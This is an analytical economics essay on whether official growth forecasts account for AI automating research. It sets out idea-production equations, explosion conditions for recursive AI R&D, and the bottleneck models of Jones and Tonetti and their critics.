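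The purpose of the exercise explains part of this. Participants wanted to know how well taxes, benefits, interest rates and bank supervision would hold up over five years, and job losses may matter more to that question than the source of TFP growth. But IMF staff also leave research productivity out of the data they want to monitor. Barhoumi and colleagues call for better data on AI investment, prices, exposure, adoption and use. Economists who followed only these indicators could be slow to notice if AI began to speed up research.

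Barr's three scenarios also differ in capability and adoption. In the first, adoption is gradual, productivity grows about as fast as in the late 1990s and early 2000s, or perhaps faster, and many workers retrain. In the second, adoption is rapid, and AI agents replace many professional and service workers in a "jobless boom". In the third, progress stalls for lack of training data, electricity or capital, and productivity gains are modest and fade. His prepared descriptions of the scenarios give research no role. According to National Mortgage News, however, he said at the event that "we are closer to the first scenario" and included AI's contribution to research and development in it.

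Growth theorists would look for automated research in the most extreme scenario, but Barr put AI's contribution to research in a fairly ordinary one. That makes sense if he was thinking of AI as a tool that researchers use, like a microscope. In a footnote to the speech, he explains that AI could raise productivity growth without lifting it far above its long-run trend, because the effects of earlier innovations are fading and the economy may need new ones such as AI just to stop growth from slowing. Baily and colleagues similarly argue that if the gains from machine learning are running out, generative AI will have to contribute as much as machine learning did through companies like Amazon and Facebook just to keep productivity growth at its recent rate.

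There is a strong argument that ordinary forecasts leave out less than they seem to. A forecaster who projects TFP growth at its past average already assumes that people will keep finding ideas at roughly the past rate, with whatever tools they have by then. If AI only takes over the contribution that computers used to make, the forecast already includes it, and adding a separate research effect would count it twice. The argument fails if AI raises research effort much faster than it has grown in the past.

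Wynne and Derr are unusual in showing extreme outcomes. They chart US GDP per person since 1870 and extend it to 2050 along several lines. One line follows the historical growth rate of about 1.9% a year. Another shows a technological singularity, in which machines become more intelligent at an increasing rate and eventually produce everything, and another shows human extinction. They call both extremes hypothetical and see little evidence for either. They consider it more reasonable to assume that AI will add 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years, the low end of a Goldman Sachs range that runs up to 3.0.

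Wynne and Derr's preferred case is a level effect, which leaves GDP per person about 3% higher. Their chart also has a singularity line, but they give no equation for it, so a reader cannot tell what it assumes about research. Later in the article they discuss AI finding new ideas, but they draw no line for it. If AI made research moderately more productive, the result would fall between a gain of 3% and a singularity, and the chart has no lines in most of that range.

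### Growth rates without a research equation

*How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), by Ayhan Kose and Kersten Stamm, gives growth rates for a set of AI scenarios in the World Bank's June forecasting report. Kose and Stamm start from a long slowdown. Potential growth, the fastest rate the world economy can sustain without causing inflation, fell from 3.6% a year in the 2000s to 2.8% in the 2010s, and they expect about 2.2% in the 2020s. Slower growth in total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for more than 40% of the decline.

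They assume that AI raises TFP growth from 2026 to 2039. The last column of the table shows their growth rates compounded over those 14 years.

| Scenario | World TFP growth a year | Basis for the figure | TFP in 2039 relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8% | Recent slowdown continues | – |
| Adds 0.6 points | 1.4% | Midpoint of published estimates | +9% |
| Adds 1 point | 1.8% | More optimistic estimates | +15% |
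| "Transformative" | 2.7% | Strongest ten-year productivity growth observed across economies | +30% |

In the transformative scenario, the world's potential growth in the 2030s exceeds its 2000s average, which would make the 2030s the strongest decade since the 1970s. An extra 0.6 points would raise growth but leave it below the 2000s average. Kose and Stamm describe all three scenarios as illustrative upper bounds because they assume the same productivity gains in poor countries as in rich ones.

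The transformative scenario applies the best that economies have achieved with human researchers to the whole world, so past experience sets the upper limit. TFP also grows at a constant rate in each scenario, so AI never causes it to accelerate.

Kose and Stamm note that most US studies estimate a one-time gain spread over about ten years, but their own scenarios continue the gain for 14. Once firms have finished adopting AI, something else has to keep TFP growing faster than before. Faster research is an obvious candidate, but Kose and Stamm do not name a source for the continued gain.

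These institutions choose a rate of total factor productivity (TFP) growth and enter it in a standard production function, so they do not need to name the mechanism that produces it. Without an equation for research, the same growth rate could come from quite different mechanisms.

Kose and Stamm cite the essay by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek among the most transformative projections. The essay puts AI's effect on innovation at one percentage point a year. As a rough calculation, adding one point to the baseline gives TFP growth of 1.8%, the same as the middle scenario, which Kose and Stamm base on estimates of cheaper tasks. Adding one point for cheaper tasks and another for innovation gives 2.8%, slightly more than the transformative scenario. The match is only approximate, because most published estimates are for rich countries rather than the world. Whether the gain came from research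 or cheaper tasks would matter after 2039, because only a gain from research could continue.

Kose and Stamm acknowledge the gap by listing the effect of AI-driven scientific discovery on the wider economy among the questions that need more research.

The omission spreads partly because institutions rely on the same outside estimates. Kose and Stamm cite Goldman Sachs's calculation for their optimistic case, and Wynne and Derr take their preferred figure from Goldman's range, much as the BIS economists did for their assumption. When several institutions publish similar estimates of the gains from AI, they may be repeating one calculation that never included automated research, so their agreement is weak evidence that such research matters little.

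Baily and colleagues avoid the problem by giving no number. They think a "noteworthy" contribution to the level of labour productivity is most likely, but see a wide range of plausible outcomes for its size and timing. They point out that the productivity surge from information technology came about fifty years after the main advances in computing. Martin Baily had helped produce the one-point estimate for innovation in the 2023 essay. He and his colleagues do not use it in the staff paper, explaining that the quantitative evidence on generative AI is still too thin.

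### Do the official forecasts change?

In June 2026 the World Bank (2026) forecast world growth of 2.5% for the year, down from 2.9% in 2025, mainly because of the conflict in the Middle East. Its AI scenarios are separate from this forecast. The abstract of the Bank's *Global Economic Prospects, June 2026* (2026) mentions broader AI adoption in its sentence on risks to the outlook. The Bank's *Global Monthly July 2026* (2026) repeats the scenarios as illustrations. The IMF's baseline, described earlier, depends on AI demand in the near term and leaves open whether productivity gains will follow.

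Federal Reserve governor Barr said that he had modestly raised his long-run estimate of the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows an economy in balance, in 2025 because of higher productivity. Faster productivity growth makes investment more attractive and leads households to save less, and both push the rate up. However, he attributed the recent gains mainly to labour-saving investment after the pandemic and to new businesses, and thought that AI might have contributed only lately. He did not mention research as a reason for raising his estimate.

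Automated research could also affect the economy before it raises output. Barhoumi and colleagues explain that real interest rates could rise straight away if investors came to expect very fast growth. Heavily indebted governments would then pay more interest before the extra growth brought in more tax. They find limited evidence in current interest rates that investors expect extremely rapid growth soon. This gives the official forecasts some support, but investors may also be leaving out automated research.

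### Where "omission" is accurate

The growth figures leave out automated research. Kose and Stamm, Barr, and Wynne and Derr all cite or assume productivity gains, but none calculates how much AI would add to research. The written scenarios from the IMF workshop also leave it out, even though under their assumptions AI could do much of the research itself.

Some of the economists have considered AI's role in research. Barhoumi and colleagues discuss both AI-assisted research and the automation of AI research, and Baily and colleagues make AI's effect on invention a central part of their paper. But the IMF note, the staff paper, Barr's speech and the Dallas article all carry notices that the views are not necessarily those of the institution. The World Bank printed its scenarios in its main forecasting report, which brings them closer to an official position, but research appears there in only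 a few words.

A forecaster might raise a productivity trend slightly to allow for AI-driven research without saying so, and published documents cannot show whether this happens. Evidence from the IMF, the World Bank and the Federal Reserve also doesn't establish what the ECB, the Bank of England, the BIS or asset managers such as BlackRock do, so their 2026 publications need a separate check. At least one private publication, the Anthropic Institute's working paper, does include an explicit research channel, but it comes from an AI developer rather than a bank.

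| Institution | Document | Date | Treatment of research | Effect on baseline forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF staff | Barhoumi and colleagues | April 2026 | Discussed in words; absent from the scenario results | None shown |
| World Bank | World Bank AI scenarios | June 2026 | Mentioned in words and as an open question; TFP growth assumed | None; baseline TFP growth stays at 0.8% |
| Federal Reserve Board and Brookings economists | Baily and colleagues, staff paper | September 2025 version | Central argument, in words | None shown; expects a higher level of productivity, without a figure |
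| Federal Reserve Board and Brookings economists | Baily and colleagues, follow-up | June 2026 | "Clear signs" that AI makes research more efficient | None shown |
| Federal Reserve governor | Barr, speech | February 2026 | In words; added to the gradual scenario in a spoken remark | None attributed to research |
| Dallas Fed economists | Wynne and Derr | June 2025, revised November | Discussed in words; no line on the chart | None shown |

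## What happens to growth when research is automated?

If AI took over research while people still did much of the other work, the long-run growth rate of TFP would roughly double. This result combines semi-endogenous growth theory with the best-known estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find. Growth would keep accelerating only if ideas got harder to find more slowly than that estimate implies, or if machines also took over most of production. Both results depend on an equation for research, which the institutions' models lack.

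### The idea production equation

Growth theorists write the growth rate of TFP as

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as much effort makes TFP grow twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort speeds growth up by only 41%, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort raises TFP only half as fast once A has doubled.

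Romer's 1990 theory corresponds to a β of zero. TFP then grows at a constant rate if the number of researchers is constant, and its growth accelerates if the number rises. But the number of researchers has risen greatly over the past century, while technology in the leading economies has advanced at a roughly constant rate. Charles Jones therefore proposed in 1995 that β is above zero, which is the basis of semi-endogenous growth theory.

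Suppose research effort grows at n a year. Rising effort pushes the growth rate of A up, and rising difficulty pushes it down. The two cancel out when

β × growth rate of A = λ × n

so the steady growth rate of A is λn/β. If TFP grew faster than this, ideas would get harder to find faster than effort increased, and growth would slow down again.

Long-run growth therefore depends on how fast research effort grows, while the amount of effort affects only the level of TFP. If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, a sudden tenfold rise in research effort makes TFP grow ten times as fast at first, but growth slows as the easier ideas run out. Eventually TFP is about 2.1 times as high as it would otherwise have been (10^(1/3.1)), and it grows at the old rate.

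### How fast ideas get harder to find

The β of 3.1 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper measures research productivity, which is the growth that each unit of research effort produces, across industries, products and firms. With λ set to 1, research productivity falls β times as fast as A grows, so β is the rate of that decline divided by the growth rate of A. This gives a β of about 3.1 for the whole US economy. At that value, each doubling of TFP multiplies the research needed to keep growth at the same rate by about 8.6 (2^3.1).

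Trammell and Korinek report the same estimate in two other forms. The 2023 version of their survey puts φ, defined as 1 − β, at about −2, which makes β about 3. The 2025 revision puts λ/β at about one-third. Setting λ to 1 is a convention, because Bloom and colleagues estimated only this ratio. Trammell and Korinek add that the data therefore cannot show whether λ and β are both high or both low.

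The estimate of β varies widely between fields. According to Bloom and colleagues, doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is just over four doublings, and chip density doubled more than twenty times over the same period. That implies a β of about 0.2 for chips, so for the same proportional progress, the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen far less for chips than it has in general.

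A β of 3.1 also implies that recent growth has depended on the expansion of research. Research effort has to grow by about 2.8% a year to sustain US business TFP growth of 0.9% a year. It can grow this fast while the share of the population working in research rises, but eventually it can grow no faster than the population. If the population grew by 1% a year, TFP growth would settle at 0.32% a year.

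### When machines do the research

Now suppose that AI systems can do every research task, and that firms and governments spend a constant share of output on them. Research effort then grows as fast as output instead of as fast as the number of researchers. Output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital and L is labour, which grows at n a year. Ideas raise output, output buys research, and research produces more ideas.

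To see how strong this loop is, set α to one-third, λ to 1 and β to 3.1, and suppose that TFP rises by an extra 1%:

1. Once capital has caught up, output is 1.5% higher, because the gain is 1/(1 − α) times the rise in TFP.
2. Spending on research, and so research effort, is also 1.5% higher.
3. The extra effort raises TFP by a further 0.48% (1.5/3.1).

The next trip around the loop adds 0.23% and the one after that 0.11%. The total is 1.94%, so the loop almost doubles the original gain. It does the same to the growth rate:

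steady growth rate of A = λn / (β − λ/(1 − α))

With these numbers, TFP growth rises from n/3.1 to n/1.6, where n is the population growth rate. If n is 1%, TFP growth rises from 0.32% to 0.63% a year, which is still below the US average since 1987.

If each trip added more than the one before, the economy would have no steady growth rate, and growth would increase without bound. This happens when

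λ/(1 − α) > β

The left side is 1.5 and the right side is 3.1, so the condition fails. Equivalently, λ/β has to exceed labour's weight in production, but λ/β is 0.32 and labour's weight is 0.67. Only the ratio of λ to β matters, so setting λ to 1 by convention does not affect the result.

Trammell and Korinek derive the same condition by building on an example from Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019), whose paper is the starting point for much of this literature. In the example, the population is constant. If λ/(1 − α) is greater than β, the equations give infinite output at a finite date. If the two are equal, output grows exponentially. If λ/(1 − α) is smaller, growth gradually fades because automated research cannot make up for the lack of population growth.

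In the 2025 revision of the survey, Trammell and Korinek find that automating research raises long-run growth by half, from n/3 to n/2, rather than doubling it. They simplify production to A × L, so a 1% rise in A raises output by 1% instead of 1.5%, and each round of research brings in less money for the next. Growth still does not explode. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) also studies an economy that buys part of its research with output. Its steady growth rate depends on the same comparison between λ and β(1 − α) and is driven by population growth. Higher spending on research raises the level of output but not the long-run growth rate.

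In practice AI might do only some research tasks. If it does half, and people and machines can substitute for each other fairly easily, growth rises from n/3.1 to n/2.35, or by about a third. If the remaining tasks are hard to replace, they become bottlenecks and the gain is smaller.

### Why the doubling may be too low

A long-run growth rate is a poor guide to the first decades after automation. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Joe Carlsmith that the brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. They calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The capacity of these chips had doubled about every ten months for six years. Research effort could therefore rise very quickly, even if only a small part of this capacity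 went to research.

Research effort could keep rising for some time before the long-run limits applied. Information processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of US GDP, so spending on it could rise a lot. During this period, TFP could grow much faster than n/1.6. Trammell and Korinek add that the surge might not be temporary in practice, since faster research would also speed up the development of machines that could take over production.

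The estimate of λ/β may also be too low for AI. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that the average ability of researchers has fallen as more people have gone into research. Part of the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured would then reflect weaker researchers instead of harder problems. Correcting for this, they put λ/β at about 3/5. AI developers could avoid the fall in average ability by running many copies of their best model.

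With λ/β at three-fifths and α at one-third, automating research raises long-run TFP growth tenfold, from 0.6n to 6n, whereas it only doubles growth when λ/β is one-third. The finding that growth stays bounded is secure at the lower ratio, but three-fifths is close to the threshold of two-thirds, so a small error in either number could turn steady growth into an explosion.

Machines might also have a higher λ than people. Adding human researchers means adding separate brains that communicate slowly, whereas extra computing power can go into one larger system. A larger system might search combinations of ideas too large for a person to hold in mind, which would lower β. Neither effect has been measured, because nobody has yet observed fully automated research.

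Cheaper AI has a similar effect. The calculation above assumes that a given amount of output always buys the same amount of research effort. If the cost of that effort falls by c a year, the long-run rate becomes (n + c)/1.6. With n at 1% and c at 5%, TFP grows by 3.75% a year. Most of the growth then comes from improvements in AI, so the model has to include what causes those improvements.

### When machines also do the production

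The explosion condition depends on α as well as on research. As machines take over more of production, α rises, and each increase in TFP leads to more capital, more output and more spending on research. In the table, λ stays at 1, β stays at 3.1, and AI is assumed to do all research.

| Capital's weight in production (α) | λ/(1 − α) | Long-run TFP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5 | n/1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | n/1.1 |
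| 0.6 | 2.5 | n/0.6 |
| 0.68 | 3.1 | No steady rate; growth accelerates |
| 0.95 | 20 | No steady rate; growth accelerates |
| 1 | Infinite | No steady rate; growth accelerates |

Automated research therefore makes growth accelerate once α reaches about 0.68, roughly double its present value, even though people still do part of the work. When α is 1, machines can do everything, and growth accelerates for any finite β.

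Full automation of production accelerates growth even if people still do all the research. Output is then A × K, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines, so doubling the number of machines doubles output. If the economy invests a constant share s of its output and machines do not wear out, K grows at a rate of s × A. Human research raises A, which raises this growth rate.

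Suppose capital grows by 10% a year at the start and human researchers keep raising TFP by 0.9% a year. Growth accelerates even without automated research, but the capital stock takes about 120 years to reach a growth rate of 30% a year. If AI also does the research, starting from the same effort and with a β of 3.1, the capital stock reaches that rate in about 30 years.

Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines replace labour but land and other fixed resources keep a 5% weight in production. These resources prevent automated production alone from accelerating growth. With TFP growth of 0.9%, output grows at a constant 18% a year (0.9/0.05). If research is automated as well, λ/(1 − α) is 20, far above 3.1, so growth accelerates despite the fixed resources.

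Trammell and Korinek also describe a model, based on work by the economist Robin Hanson, in which growth accelerates without any research. Firms in the model improve their technology as a by-product of production, so more output leads to more learning, which raises output further. If machines do a large enough share of the work, growth increases without limit.

Overall, they judge that automating production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while the effect of automating research alone is more ambiguous. The institutions' forecasts assume neither full automation of production nor automated research.

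Trammell and Korinek say economists have concentrated on production because it is better understood than research and because past automation mostly affected less skilled work. The second reason no longer holds for AI. Eloundou and colleagues, whose exposure figures Acemoglu used, found "scientists and researchers" to be the most exposed of 11 groups of jobs.

In the 2023 version of their survey, they also point to a norm among growth economists of studying only cases where long-run growth is roughly constant. Even Aghion, Jones and Jones gave less attention to the case where machines can easily replace researchers, partly because investment alone then produces explosive growth. Constant growth is a sensible test for a model of the past two centuries, but it gives no reason to rule out acceleration once machines can do what only people could do before.

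### When AI improves AI

The condition for unbounded growth is much easier to meet in AI R&D. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which builds still better systems. This loop does not have to pass through the rest of the economy, so it could run much faster than the loop in which economic output funds research.

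Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how this changes the equation. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on it. Research effort is then the available computing power C multiplied by A:

growth rate of A = θ × (C × A)^λ × A^(−β) = θ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If computing power is fixed, growth accelerates when λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of virtual researchers, but it also makes the next doubling harder. For growth to accelerate, the added researchers must more than make up for that difficulty.

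The evidence suggests that automating AI research might make software progress accelerate. Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Eth and Davidson, who found that the computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown somewhat more slowly, so λ/β is above 1. If λ is 1, β for software is below 1, compared with 3.1 for the whole economy. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reaches the same conclusion and suggests that AI could improve dramatically within months on a fixed stock of computing power.

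β may be lower for software because AI is a young field in which researchers have not yet used up the easier ideas, but chips are decades old and their β is lower still. A more worrying possibility is that the figure is wrong. Over the same years, AI companies acquired far more computing power for experiments and far more data. If some of the progress came from these, the method attributes too much of it to researchers and underestimates β. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how the usual argument infers an explosion from past growth rates in this way, and explains that limits on running research in parallel could delay one.

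Treating efficiency as if it were ability is also a problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the usual model implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore distinguishes efficiency (research output per unit of computing power) from capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all). It adapts Aghion, Jones and Jones's model, replacing capital with computing power. Ord similarly argues that a model of efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour but leaves out any rise in the AI's intelligence.

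A low β for software also does not make batteries or medicines easier to improve. It increases the research effort available for them, but ideas in those fields still get harder to find at their own rate. With a β of 3.1 and a λ of 1, a thousandfold rise in research effort across the economy would eventually raise TFP about ninefold. That gain would be enormous, though far smaller than the rise in effort, and it assumes that AI can do all the research, including physical experiments.

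### Combining the feedback loops

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models AI research together with research in other sectors. The IMF staff note drew on a manuscript by the same four economists. In the model, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, which creates a technological loop. Higher output also funds more research, which creates an economic loop. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

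A simplified version with three fields shows how the loops add up. Suppose that AI does all the research on software, on chips and in the rest of the economy, and that the economy spends a constant share of output on computing power for research. No steady growth rate then exists if

(λ/β for software) + (λ/β for chips) + 1.5 × (λ/β for the rest of the economy) > 1

The last term, the loop from the previous sections, is 0.48. That is too weak to produce an explosion by itself, but it is almost half of what is needed. Even if chips never improved, a λ/β of just over 0.52 for software would be enough, which is well below Eth and Davidson's estimate.

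If AI does only 5% of the research outside software, the other two terms shrink to 5% of their size. With the β of 0.2 for chips, they add up to about 0.27, so λ/β for software has to exceed 0.73 for the total to exceed 1. The result then depends mainly on the software estimate, which is the least certain of the three.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation close to this second case, calibrated to trends in AI progress. When they fully automated software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. The six years start once software research is fully automated, so the result does not predict the calendar year in which a singularity would occur. They also found that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if task automation advances fast enough.

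Research adds far less to growth in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, which Korinek also co-wrote. Those scenarios stop at 2030, omit important parts of this feedback and do not start from fully automated software research. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that how much research adds to growth depends mostly on whether its gains feed back into further research.

Even if growth becomes faster than exponential, it may not end in a singularity. Ord explains that economists usually assume the speed of progress depends on A raised to some power, and under that assumption any growth faster than exponential does end in a singularity. If the speed depends on A × log(A) instead, A grows as a double exponential and is finite at every date. Ord also argues that a singularity is impossible unless the time between one AI system and its successor shrinks rapidly towards zero.

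Measuring the loop at one company could also understate its strength. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. In its model, if organisations share their improvements, the industry can amplify its own progress even when no single organisation does. The model also allows self-amplification to end once research becomes hard enough.

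Researchers have yet to measure most of this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, including economic feedback, as future work. For now there are judgements, such as those in Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which puts the odds that each loop could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Economists would still have to work out how much of that AI progress reaches the rest of the economy.

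## What could stop automated research from accelerating growth?

If a few essential research tasks still needed people, these bottlenecks would eventually stop growth from accelerating, even if AI did all the other research for free. Automating the other tasks could still raise TFP a great deal, so a bottleneck usually turns a growth effect into a level effect instead of removing it. The size of the level effect depends on how easily one research task can replace another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ.

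### When a tenth of research still needs people

If σ is above 1, a drug company that is short of laboratory tests can make up for the shortage with enough computer analysis. If σ is below 1, the two tasks are complements, and the shortage of tests limits how much extra analysis can help.

Let f be the share of research spending that goes on tasks AI can take over. Then

research effort = [f × M^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − f) × H^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

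M is the amount of work on those tasks and H is the amount on tasks that only people can do, each relative to its present level. Today both are 1, so research effort is 1. If AI makes its tasks costless, M rises without limit. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so the first term shrinks to zero and research effort approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = H × (1/(1 − f))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Suppose 90% of research tasks, measured by spending, become costless and the other 10% still need people. The researchers who used to do the automated tasks might leave research or all move to the remaining tasks. If they move and are equally good at the new work, H rises tenfold. The table gives the ceiling in both cases and the eventual rise in TFP if λ is 1 and β is 3.1.

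| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort if displaced researchers leave | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| Research effort if they move to the remaining tasks | 100 times | 27 times |
| Eventual TFP if they leave | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
| Eventual TFP if they move | 4.4 times | 2.9 times |

Once research effort is close to its ceiling, it grows only as fast as the number of human researchers. TFP growth then falls back to n/3.1, the same rate as without automated research. But even the smallest gain in the table, about 37%, is more than fifty times Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66%, although it would take decades, while his estimate covers ten years.

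Leaving automated research out of a forecast is easier to defend if AI can do only a small share of research tasks. With σ at 0.3 and 10% of tasks automated, research effort rises by about 5% if the displaced researchers leave, and TFP eventually rises by 1.5%.

### Why economists expect bottlenecks

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in detail that bottlenecks, which they call weak links, will hold growth back. They set σ at 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms substitute equipment for workers. Those studies give values between about 0.3 and 0.7, which Jones and Tonetti treat as upper limits because a firm can also respond to cheaper equipment by automating more tasks.

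Spending on computers is also consistent with a low σ. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their budgets on computers as they became cheaper. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person sitting at it is not 100 million times more productive.

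Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2% if σ is 0.5, because software makes up about 2% of GDP. If AI became infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of GDP, output would rise by half if σ is 0.5 and by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3. These calculations hold the amount of all other work constant. If the workers and equipment that AI replaced moved to other tasks and were just as productive there, the gain at a σ of 0.3 would be about 78% instead of less than a fifth.

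None of this evidence measures substitution between research tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a reason to expect bottlenecks in research too. Computers invert matrices very fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI that made those decisions well would remove this particular bottleneck.

### How much past growth came from automation

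Jones and Tonetti first ask how much automation contributed to US growth. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and a firm automates a task when machines become the cheaper option. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement in machines − improvement in people)

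Baseline growth includes improvements in people and any other gains that do not come from machines. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the formula gives roughly 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%. Nearly all TFP growth therefore came from machines improving faster than people.

To reach these figures, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks, such as attaching tyres in a car factory, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one in different decades. By this measure, the automated share of tasks rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, with firms automating about 1.7% of the tasks people still did each year. Jones and Tonetti also assume the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour as the average remaining task, because machines tend to be good at what people find hard.

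They then calculate what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared, because the tasks left to people would have increasingly limited output.

The result is sensitive to its inputs. With σ at 0.1, the loss is at least 57%. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines may have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. In a January 2026 version, they described the use of ChatGPT as the key "weak link" in their results.

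### A growth explosion that takes decades

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model to project growth. The economy spends a constant share of output on research, and new ideas make machines much more productive and people slightly more productive. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so firms automate both at once. Automation therefore becomes part of the feedback loop between output and research. The model uses a λ of 1 and a β of 3, based on Bloom and colleagues.

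In one version of the simulation, machines improve as they have in American business as a whole. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | US business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' annual improvement beyond people's | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
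| Long run | 19% a year | Infinite income around 2060 |

The bottom row assumes that the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Jones and Tonetti also try a case in which 3% of tasks always need people. Growth then eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. If firms can automate every task, growth explodes in both versions.

In the US business version, however, these three cases are almost identical for 75 years. In all three, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. So if automation continues at its historical pace, whether AI can ever do the last few tasks makes little difference to a forecast for 2050.

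Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback by a number Φ (phi). Growth accelerates without limit if Φ is above 1. They estimate it as

Φ ≈ (0.5% + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / 3%

where 0.5% is people's rate of improvement and 3% is the growth of output. An automation rate of 1.7% and a σ of 0.3 give a Φ of almost 1. If σ were 0.5, Φ would be 1.3 and growth would eventually explode. If the automation rate were half as high, Φ would be 0.57 and long-run growth would be about 1.3% a year instead of 19%. The long-run result therefore depends on ChatGPT's history of automation and on an elasticity that nobody has measured for research.

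Bottlenecks in this model delay acceleration, and they prevent it only if some tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti include automated research in the model and still get a slow growth path, so their work doesn't justify leaving automated research out of forecasts.

### Which of Coey's objections survive?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers the model a reasonable way to measure past automation but a poor guide to AI. The 11 March essay responds to the January version, in which output was 4% above trend in 2040 and 19% above in 2060.

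Coey's most serious objection is that Jones and Tonetti's model cannot include a separate feedback loop in which AI improves AI. The model puts all ideas into a single stock, so a better way to train AI counts the same as a better tractor. Davidson and colleagues do separate the fields of research, and in their model growth can explode despite bottlenecks. The objection holds, but self-improving AI has bottlenecks too. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, any AI research tasks that still need people take up a growing share of research costs and eventually limit the pace of progress. Teaching AI to do more kinds of task doesn't overcome limited computing power, because the same chips then have to cover more work. Acceleration lasts only if AI also gets more research out of each chip, which has the same effect as a growing population of researchers.

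Another objection, from Coey, is that companies can direct innovation at bottleneck tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves machines by the same proportion at every task, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding them back. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports this objection with a model in which machines improve by learning from data. When tasks are complements, firms put more equipment into the tasks that have little data, so those tasks catch up and automation eventually becomes complete.

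But companies have always had reason to automate expensive work, and Jones and Tonetti's historical data already include the results. The objection therefore holds only if that incentive becomes stronger or AI makes it easier to act on, both of which are plausible. The incentive could become stronger because, as other work becomes cheap, the last tasks that people do would account for most of a company's costs.

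Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", AI systems that companies can accumulate by investing in them. This changes less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already fully replace people at any task they do cheaply enough. The disagreement is about how soon they will be able to. The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. It points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect much of AI's recent progress. Their computer industry version partly addresses this by letting all machines improve much faster, but it doesn't allow for robots suddenly becoming able to do most physical work.

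AI could also help people with bottleneck tasks without replacing them. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection. A higher figure would raise growth even if some tasks always needed people. Their historical data give little support for a higher figure, since baseline growth, which should include such help, was about −0.1% a year. But if the automation rate was half what they used, baseline growth could have been as high as 1.1%, so this objection can't be ruled out until somebody measures automation more reliably.

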